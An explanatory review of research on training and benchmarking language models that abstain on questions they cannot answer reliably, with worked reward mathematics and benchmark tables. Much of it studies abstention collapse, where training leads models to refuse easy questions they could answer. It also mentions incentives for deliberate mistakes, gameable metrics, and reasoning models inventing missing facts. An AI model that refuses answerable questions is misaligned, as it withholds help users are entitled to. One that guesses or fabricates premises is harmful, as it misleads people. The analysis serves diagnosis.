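Confidence reports become less reliable on unfamiliar questions, so a developer still has to choose the cut-off from graded answers to the kind of question the system will face. A cut-off can have a low observed error rate by luck, so *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead. If 10 of the 200 answers that pass a cut-off are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the exact 95% upper bound is about 8.3%. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, gives 13.7%. The developer picks the loosest cut-off whose bound is below the target error rate. With a target of 10%, this cut-off would qualify under the exact bound but not under Hoeffding's.

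Testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The developer therefore fixes a list of K cut-offs in advance and divides the permitted risk of failure, δ, among them. With 20 cut-offs and a δ of 5%, each bound has to hold with 99.75% probability. Dong and Shinnou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either returns a cut-off that meets the target or returns none. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but if they separate right from wrong answers poorly, few answers will pass.

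They tested the method on seven open models, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. The table shows results for four of the models on TriviaQA, with a 5% target and the exact bound. The results cover 100 random splits of the data, with one half used to choose the cut-off and the other to test it.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Splits with no cut-off | Coverage in the other splits | Error rate among answers |
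|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

As Vicuna's result illustrates, the 1 − δ guarantee covers all splits, including those that return no cut-off, which count as successes. If a procedure returns a cut-off for only 10% of splits, half of those cut-offs can miss the target while the overall risk of failure stays at 5%.

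The theorem also doesn't cover the procedure Dong and Shinnou used in their experiments. They tried every score in the data as a cut-off without dividing δ among the cut-offs, because they reasoned that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the cut-off. Fixed-sequence testing allows the full δ for each test, but only if the search stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues past failures. Still, the average error rates stayed below the target in nearly every setting.

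Even when a developer follows the theorem exactly, its guarantee depends on future questions coming from the same source as the graded ones. It also depends on how the grader defines an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if software rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, which may accept some wrong names. The guarantee applies only to the average over all answers. If one answer in six is about medicine, a system can meet a 5% target with errors in 2% of its other answers and 20% of its medical ones.

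## Rewarding abstention directly, and why training can collapse

A model trained to report its confidence answers every question, and software decides which answers to show. A simpler design lets the model reply "I don't know" and uses the scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that maximized this reward would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the answer threshold, L/(1 + L). Some training runs come close to this, but others produce a model that abstains on nearly every question, including those it could easily answer.

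### Training with +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which puts the answer threshold at 0.5. It trains with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the model abstains once and answers wrongly once on the same question. If every response except a right answer earns −1, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, the abstention beats the average of −0.5 and becomes more probable. Adding two right answers, each earning 1, would raise the average to 0.25, and the abstention would become less probable.

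The main test used CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 retrieved web pages each. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

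Compared with training for accuracy alone, TruthRL produces about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Its abstention behavior also transferred sensibly to school arithmetic, where the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, while the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3%.

A more elaborate reward did worse. Wei and colleagues listed the questions that the original model never got right in 256 attempts and gave a full point for abstaining on them. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They think this happened because the list stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

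The choice of grader mattered much more. When a simple rule-based program graded the answers instead of a language model, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

### How losses on hard questions suppress easy answers

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can end like this. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the answer threshold is 0.82. The model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

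Suppose the model starts out answering everything, and early in training it can adjust only its overall probability of answering. It averages −1.475 points per question. Any drop in that probability raises the average, so training makes the model less likely to answer easy questions as well as hard ones.

This happens whenever average accuracy is below the answer threshold, because answering every question then loses points on average. Here average accuracy is 55%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold would be 50%, and training would not push the same model to answer less often.

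Che and colleagues prove that a model would keep answering easy questions if it could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. In their analysis, the decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal of confidence plus a bias that all questions share, and the bias can fall long before the model learns to use the signal well.

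The same mechanism may explain why Wu and colleagues' first model abstained too much regardless of the threshold in its prompt. Their penalty of t/(1 − t) points grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, so a few prompts with thresholds near 1 could dominate the average.

### Why the pull back to the starting model disappears

Developers usually add a penalty to the reward to stop a model from drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. Its gradient shrinks at the same time as the reward's, so it can't be relied on to stop a slide towards total refusal.

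Let π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) be the probability that the model answers a question, where v is a score that training can raise or lower. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns m = q − (1 − q)L on average. The expected reward is πm. Since dπ/dv = π(1 − π), the gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is π(1 − π)m.

For a choice between answering and abstaining, the KL divergence from a starting probability π₀ is

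π ln(π/π₀) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))

Its derivative with respect to π is ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀)), which is simply v − v₀. Multiplying by π(1 − π) again gives the derivative with respect to v. If the KL term has weight β, the total push on v is

π(1 − π) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Both forces are multiplied by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. The pull inside the brackets grows as v falls, but slowly. If the model starts out answering 90% of the time and β is 0.01, the pull is only 0.11 when π reaches 0.0001, and multiplying by π(1 − π) reduces it to about 0.00001.

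The KL penalty is also too small to discourage refusal in the first place. If a model initially answers 90% of questions, refusing all of them gives a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, which lowers the reward by only 0.023 points at this β, while in the earlier example refusing everything raises it by 1.33 points per question.

Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help, because it becomes infinite as π approaches zero, and its derivative, π − π₀, stays close to −0.9 when the model has almost stopped answering. But reinforcement learning for language models normally uses the first direction. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fails in the same way as the usual KL term.

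Meanwhile, the reward curve looks much as it would in a successful run. A model that never answers scores exactly zero, so in the example the average reward rises from −1.33 towards 0 as coverage collapses. When π is small, v changes at roughly the rate πm, so π shrinks at roughly the rate π²|m|. This gives π ≈ 1/(|m|t), where t is training time, and the average loss π|m| is about 1/t. The reward therefore rises steeply and then levels off.

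### How group normalization can erase the penalty

Standard GRPO also divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which causes a separate problem once answers become rare.

Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question, and seven are abstentions, which score 0. If the one answer is wrong and scores −4.5, the group's average is −0.56 and its standard deviation is 1.49, so the answer's normalized score is −2.65. If the answer is right and scores 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its normalized score is +2.65. In a group of G responses with only one answer, the answer's normalized score is always −√(G − 1) if it is wrong and +√(G − 1) if it is right, regardless of the size of the penalty.

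Right and wrong answers then have equal and opposite effects on the model's tendency to answer, so it learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4.5, this includes questions it gets right 50% to 82% of the time, where answering loses points on average under the intended rule.

When answers are common in the group, the penalty does affect training, making the model less likely to answer these same questions. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers such questions.

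A developer can avoid this by subtracting the average without doing the division, but that doesn't prevent the collapse. Skipping groups in which every response is an abstention, a popular way to save computation, doesn't prevent it either. Che and colleagues show that skipping these groups leaves the expected push per sampled response unchanged.

### Collapse within ten steps

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions that the model nearly always gets right with questions it mostly gets wrong, so that average accuracy was below the threshold. They required the model's first token to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so that they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

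The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. The model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model had learned to refuse questions it could still answer. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 94 to 97% of them right.

In a control, they kept the hard questions in the training mix but removed their effect on the reward gradient. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. After the collapse, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions had size 0, and the KL gradient had size below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control, the reward gradient had size 108.

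A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model started differently because the model already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median chance of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained some or all of the time on many questions. The theory allows for this recovery because the push on easy questions never quite reaches zero, but how long it takes depends heavily on details of the model. None of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs recovered.

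These experiments make collapse easy because the researchers built the question mixture to meet their condition, and the model had to decide with its first token, before any reasoning. They didn't test refusals in free text. But the condition is common. They cite a factual benchmark from late 2025 that gives +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, on which at least 33 of about 36 leading models scored below zero.

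### Keeping abstention out of the training

Che and colleagues propose a remedy close to RLCR, with the answer threshold applied only when the model is in use. The reward is the same except that a right answer earns α points instead of 1, so a model that is right with probability q and reports confidence c earns on average

αq − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

The derivative with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability of being right, and it has no factor that shrinks towards zero. If the model reports 0 on a question it gets right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8, which pushes the reported confidence strongly back up. In a simulation where the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, the model trained to abstain answered none and the model trained on confidence reports answered 44.2%. The protection depends on having a slope everywhere, and switching off the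 Brier signal for confidences below the threshold brought the collapse back.

The weight α has to be large enough, because the model can also change q. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is α − 1 + 2c. With α at 0, this is negative whenever confidence is below 50%, which gives the model an incentive to make deliberate mistakes. With α above 1, it is positive at every confidence level, so a more accurate answer always increases the expected reward.

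RLCR, where α is 1, is exactly on the boundary, consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof. The slope there is 2c, which is zero when the model reports zero confidence, so a first small improvement on a question it considers hopeless earns no reward. With α at 2, the value Che and colleagues used, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.13 points, compared with 0.03 under RLCR. RLCR's accuracy held up well in its own training domain, so being on the boundary does not seem to have hurt it much there.

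Three 1.5-billion-parameter runs trained on confidence reports used the same question mixture that had caused the collapse, but improved on every measure. Coverage rose from 47% to around 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

A simple trained readout extracted these models' confidence from their internal activity, so the models did not have to state it in words. A written report consists of sampled tokens, so if a model became almost certain to write "0%", the gradient on those tokens would shrink too. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident.

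### A race between accuracy and abstention

The analysis so far treats the model's chance of being right as fixed. But the same reward also teaches the model to answer better, which can prevent collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, the model abstained on about 2% of the problems and answered 70.1% of the rest correctly.

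They add L to every payoff, which changes nothing in GRPO because the group average rises by the same amount. Abstaining then pays L for certain, a right answer pays 1 + L and a wrong one pays 0. If p is the model's accuracy when it answers, answering pays more on average when p(1 + L) > L. Training therefore favours abstention when

p < L/(1 + L), or equivalently L > p/(1 − p)

The first form is Che and colleagues' condition for collapse, with average accuracy in place of p. The second gives a critical penalty that a developer can calculate before training. At an accuracy of 0.701, it is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models for 100 steps on either side of it:

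| Penalty | Multiple of the critical penalty | Answer threshold | Abstention on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | ¼ | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the models abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At the lower penalties, they answered nearly everything, including most problems on which their chance of success was below the threshold. The reward mainly changed the models' overall willingness to answer. At a penalty of 2.93, the model was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in five or fewer of eight attempts and on 1% of the others.

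The run with a penalty of 2.93 didn't collapse, although its starting accuracy of 0.70 was below the threshold of 0.75. Its accuracy passed 0.75 within 40 steps, while it was still answering, and from then on answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Abstaining on hard problems can't account for much of this rise, because accuracy also rose from about 0.72 to 0.79 in the runs with the lowest penalty, which hardly abstained. At the highest penalty, the model needed an accuracy of 0.90 but reached at most 0.80 before it stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80.

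So the model's accuracy has to reach the threshold before it stops answering, because after that it gets no more feedback on its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The model got a guaranteed reward for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a proof, so this claim served as "I don't know". It got a reward for showing that the conclusion doesn't follow only if a program accepted its evidence.

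In a control, they replaced the program with a lottery that gave rewards equally often at the start but ignored whether the evidence was valid. In nine pairs of runs that began on the losing side of the critical payoff, all nine lottery runs collapsed onto the sure reward. With the checking program, five runs kept making the riskier judgement, two were undecided and two collapsed.

### Generous, then cut

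This suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with rewards that favour attempting an answer, to raise accuracy, then switches to the intended rewards once the improved model is on the right side of the condition.

On the harder logic puzzles, the original model produced valid evidence 66% of the time. When it was trained from the start at a payoff 8% below the critical payoff, it made the riskier judgement less often in the cases that called for it. The rate fell to between 4% and 15%, and was between 20% and 47% after 160 steps. Training first with a more generous payoff raised the model's success rate to 77%. Three runs from this improved model, at the same payoff as before, never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

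For abstention, the schedule would start with a small penalty and switch to a larger one later. If the mathematics model's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 under the small penalty, the critical penalty would rise from 2.34 to about 3.8. A penalty of 9 would still require 90% accuracy before the switch. The researchers tried the schedule only on the logic puzzles. It also only prevents collapse, so a model that answers everything at 79% accuracy would still have to learn which questions to leave out.

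### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL succeeded. Its penalty was 1, so the intended threshold was already 0.5 and group normalization did not distort it. Its data were also probably easy enough to avoid the condition for collapse.

TruthRL's figures only partly support the second reason. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average reward is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstaining earns 0. With retrieved web pages, untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored +5.3 points per hundred CRAG questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored +10.6, so answering earned more on average than abstaining even before training. Without the pages, they scored −4.4 and −17.4. These are test scores, but the training questions came from the same benchmark.

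Training without the pages reduced Llama's coverage from 85% to 55% and Qwen's from 79% to 34%. The abstention was selective, since Qwen lost only 6 right answers per hundred questions, compared with 39 wrong ones. So a starting accuracy below the threshold doesn't always lead to collapse. One difference is that TruthRL's models reason step by step before they answer or abstain, while Che and colleagues' models had to choose with their first token. Reasoning may give the model better information about the particular question, so that the decision depends less on a bias shared across questions, but neither paper tests this.

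The failed TruthRL run with the rule-based grader fits the condition well. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers measured accuracy. If that pushes it below 50%, the model has the same incentive as one that really is that inaccurate.

### Selecting answers after training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B. They did twelve reinforcement learning runs, three for each of four recipes, with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the answer threshold. For the second component, they trained an adapted copy of the model to judge whether an answer is right, using 8,000 of the original model's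 graded answers.

The table gives coverage, then the error rate among answers, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 taken together.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (unfamiliar questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4%, 42.9% | 57.1%, 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | 27.6%, 22.1% | 10.0%, 48.5% |
| Cut-off on the original model's P(True) | 20.2%, 23.0% | 10.7%, 63.6% |
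| Trained selector | 30.9%, 14.5% | 9.5%, 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple P(True) cut-off, and a larger share of them were right. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the cut-off showed only 2 of 2,000. On NQ-Open, even the selector scored below a system that never answers, because only 57% of the answers it showed were right and both thresholds are higher than that.

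The four recipes differed in how many responses they compared at a time, how many thresholds they used for each question, and whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these choices made a reliable difference, because the results varied too much between runs. Terven and colleagues point out that raising t lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount. If every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the group average removes that change, and the model gets no signal about the penalty. It needs groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

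The comparison doesn't show that selectors beat reinforcement learning in general. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000. Even so, three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. Both methods also graded answers by exact matching, which was too strict. A human review of 150 responses found that 40 the software had marked wrong were right.

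Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, made a fairer comparison by training the answering model in both methods. Their method, TAPS, first uses reinforcement learning to improve accuracy alone. It then fits a small classifier to the model's internal activity to estimate whether each answer is right, and withholds answers that score below a cut-off. For every comparison, they set the cut-off so that TAPS answered as many questions as the model trained to abstain.

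Across three models, three sets of factual questions and three versions of TruthRL's reward, the error rate among answers averaged 26.0% for TAPS and 27.4% for TruthRL. TAPS had the lower rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. Its lead came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. TAPS also beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method for abstention, by 9.4 points.

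Zhang and colleagues also found that TruthRL's advantage over the original model came from better answers, not from better choices about which answers to withhold. At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors only by correcting wrong answers or by withholding more of them. About 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model would have got wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model at the same coverage, did about as well, at 85%.

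Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it abstains on 30, of which it would have gotten 25 wrong. It then gives 70 answers with 15 errors, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects 4 of those errors, the rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at abstaining.

With TAPS, the developer can change coverage by moving the cut-off. For a model trained to abstain, even retraining with a different reward may not change coverage much. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which correspond to answer thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. Group normalization may partly explain this, because when a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the normalized scores are the same for all three rewards. Wei and colleagues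 found a larger effect on CRAG, where abstention rose from 15% to 34% over the same range of rewards.

TAPS has drawbacks too. Training for accuracy often made the model's confidence signals worse, particularly in Llama, so the developer has to fit the classifier after that training, on newly graded answers. The classifier must also run alongside the model, which isn't necessary for a model that has learned to abstain.

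### Signs of collapse during training

Before training a model to abstain, a developer can compare the model's accuracy on the questions it answers with the answer threshold. The developer should measure accuracy with the same grader used in training, since a strict grader can put even a capable model's accuracy below the threshold.

During training, it is more useful to track coverage on a fixed set of questions that the starting model reliably got right than to track average reward or total coverage. Average reward rises in good and bad runs alike, and a drop in total coverage is ambiguous because a model that answered everything is supposed to answer less. In Che and colleagues' runs, coverage on the fixed set would have revealed the collapse within ten steps.

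The developer can then force the model to answer the same questions. If it still gets 95% of them right when forced but otherwise abstains on almost all of them, it is abstaining on questions it can answer. If forced accuracy has also dropped, the training has damaged the model's ability to answer, and changing the penalty alone may not repair it.

Gradient size helps to interpret a flat reward curve. Small gradients are a warning only when coverage is also low, because a model that has learned the task has small gradients too. If the reward and KL gradients are both close to zero while the model refuses easy questions, further training is unlikely to help soon. The 7-billion-parameter run, for example, spent 6,000 steps near zero. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the penalty would take much less compute than waiting for a recovery.

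## Testing whether a trained model abstains for the right reasons

A model can get through training without collapsing and still abstain on the wrong questions, and a single summary figure may not show it. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
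| Bold | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 22% |
| Cautious | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The bold model has higher accuracy, but a larger share of its answers are wrong than of the cautious model's. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the cautious model scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.7 points.

Testers should report accuracy, coverage and error rate among answers together, because each is easy to game on its own. Guessing at every question brings coverage to 100% and can only raise accuracy. A model that answers one easy question correctly out of 100 and abstains on the rest has an error rate among answers of 0%.

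Even together, these figures don't show whether the cautious model abstained on the right questions. Suppose a tester makes it answer the 50 questions it skipped. If it gets 5 right, abstaining prevented 45 errors and lost only 5 right answers. If it gets 30 right, abstaining prevented 20 errors and lost 30 right answers. Its row in the table is the same in both cases. A risk-coverage curve would show the difference for a model that gives a confidence score with every answer, but if a model only says "I don't know", the tester has to force it to answer.

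### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers and lets models abstain. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader, another language model, marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

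The models have no search engine or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of right answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of wrong ones and a the number of abstentions. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so the answer threshold is 0.5. The instruction to answer only when confident suggests a higher threshold, so a model that follows it closely may withhold answers that would have raised its score.

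A model that abstains on everything scores 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested in November 2025, because only three scored above zero. None of the tested models came close to abstaining on everything. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. Reporting accuracy alongside the index would also make such a model easy to identify, because its accuracy would be zero.

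The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is i/(p + i + a), the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, whereas the error rate among answers measures how often an answer given to a user is wrong. In the invented table, the "hallucination rate" is 20/30, or 67%, for the bold model and 5/55, or 9%, for the cautious model.

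The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the bold model learns the right answers to the ten questions on which it abstained. It now gives 80 right answers and the same 20 wrong ones. Its error rate among answers falls from 22% to 20%, but its "hallucination rate" rises from 67% to 100%, because it no longer abstains on any of the questions it doesn't get right.

Real models differ in this way too. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a "hallucination rate" of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply that 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku abstained far more often when it didn't have the correct answer, but it answered so few questions correctly that more than half of its answers were still wrong.

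### Leading models in fall 2026

The best index in November 2025 was 4.8, for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, even though the new version is harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or faulty.

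| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rates for Opus and Google's two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Fable's rate, Opus's accuracy and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, rates and index scores, again excluding partly correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Fable, so its accuracy must be between Opus's and Fable's.

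Strong models differ widely in how often they guess. Fable guesses more often than Opus when it doesn't have the answer, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it has learned more. Which model scores best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 1-point penalty, Fable is well ahead. With a 3-point penalty, Fable, Carbon and Argon are nearly level, at 43, 44 and 42 points per hundred questions. With a 9-point penalty, Argon would score about 29 and Fable about −29. Fable might do better if its instructions stated the larger penalty, since models abstain somewhat more when told that mistakes lose more points.

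A low "hallucination rate" alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. A model that small can't have memorized much specialist knowledge, so it probably abstains on most of the questions.

Comparing rates across versions of the benchmark is also unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published at the end of September, reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the old questions. A month later, its rate on the new ones was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. The correction of faulty questions may explain the difference. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and such cases could make up a large share of a cautious model's few recorded errors.

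Developers' own figures may measure something different again. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI changed these to 9.4% and 2% within hours. Both sources show an improvement, but their figures for GPT-6 Astra differ by more than a factor of ten.

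These results don't show which training method was responsible. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its predecessor but was only slightly more accurate, so its tendency to answer must have changed more than its knowledge. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which would fit training that gives up some right answers to avoid errors. But either pattern could come from fine-tuning, a reward for abstaining, a reward for accurate confidence reports, or a separate component that withholds answers.

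### Questions that have no definite answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so abstaining is right only when the model doesn't know it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of reasons to abstain. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and sorts them into six kinds. Most of the examples here are invented.

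| Kind | Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How long until AI takes over the world? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Australia move its capital to Sydney? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is Australia's prime minister now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is Canberra nicer than Sydney? |
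| Underspecified context | The problem lacks a necessary detail | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | When did the war end? |

Abstention here means any reply that avoids a definite answer, including asking for a missing detail, such as a dog's weight, or pointing out a false premise. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model classified whether each reply abstained and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

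To make questions with missing premises, the researchers took problems from mathematics and science tests and deleted everything before the final question. They also kept the original problems, so a model can't do well just by learning to abstain on this type of question.

The models, which included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several sizes of Llama, dated from 2024 and early 2025. Their recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions that lacked necessary information. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters hardly changed Llama's average recall. More accurate models tended to abstain better on school arithmetic with missing premises, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

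### What reasoning training did to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning and s1.1, which was made from Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had targeted. When a problem lacked a number, they often made one up and used it to solve the problem.

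Longer reasoning didn't fix this. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Another comparison used copies of the Tülu 3 models that their developers released after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then preference training raised recall for most kinds of question, but recall fell after reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite right answers makes a model too ready to give definite answers elsewhere. This is plausible, since a model trained only on problems with an answer is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem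 can't be solved.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Counting these doubts as abstention raised recall but also flagged more questions that the model should have answered. Telling the models when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions, so at least part of the problem is their default behavior.

These models are now old, but current ones may show a trace of the same effect. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's "hallucination rate" is 4% at medium reasoning effort, compared with 11% at high effort in October. But Fable's rate works out at just under 60% at each of its three highest settings, so more reasoning doesn't always lead to more guessing.

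### Why training on unknown facts may not transfer

Most of the training methods in earlier sections use factual questions with known answers. The model can learn from these to recognize when it hasn't memorized a fact, perhaps because a name is unfamiliar or several answers seem about equally likely.

Those cues can be missing when the question itself is the problem. The question about the dog's medicine contains nothing unfamiliar, and the arithmetic is easy once the model assumes a weight. If it assumes 10 kilograms every time, all its sampled answers will agree on 50 milligrams.

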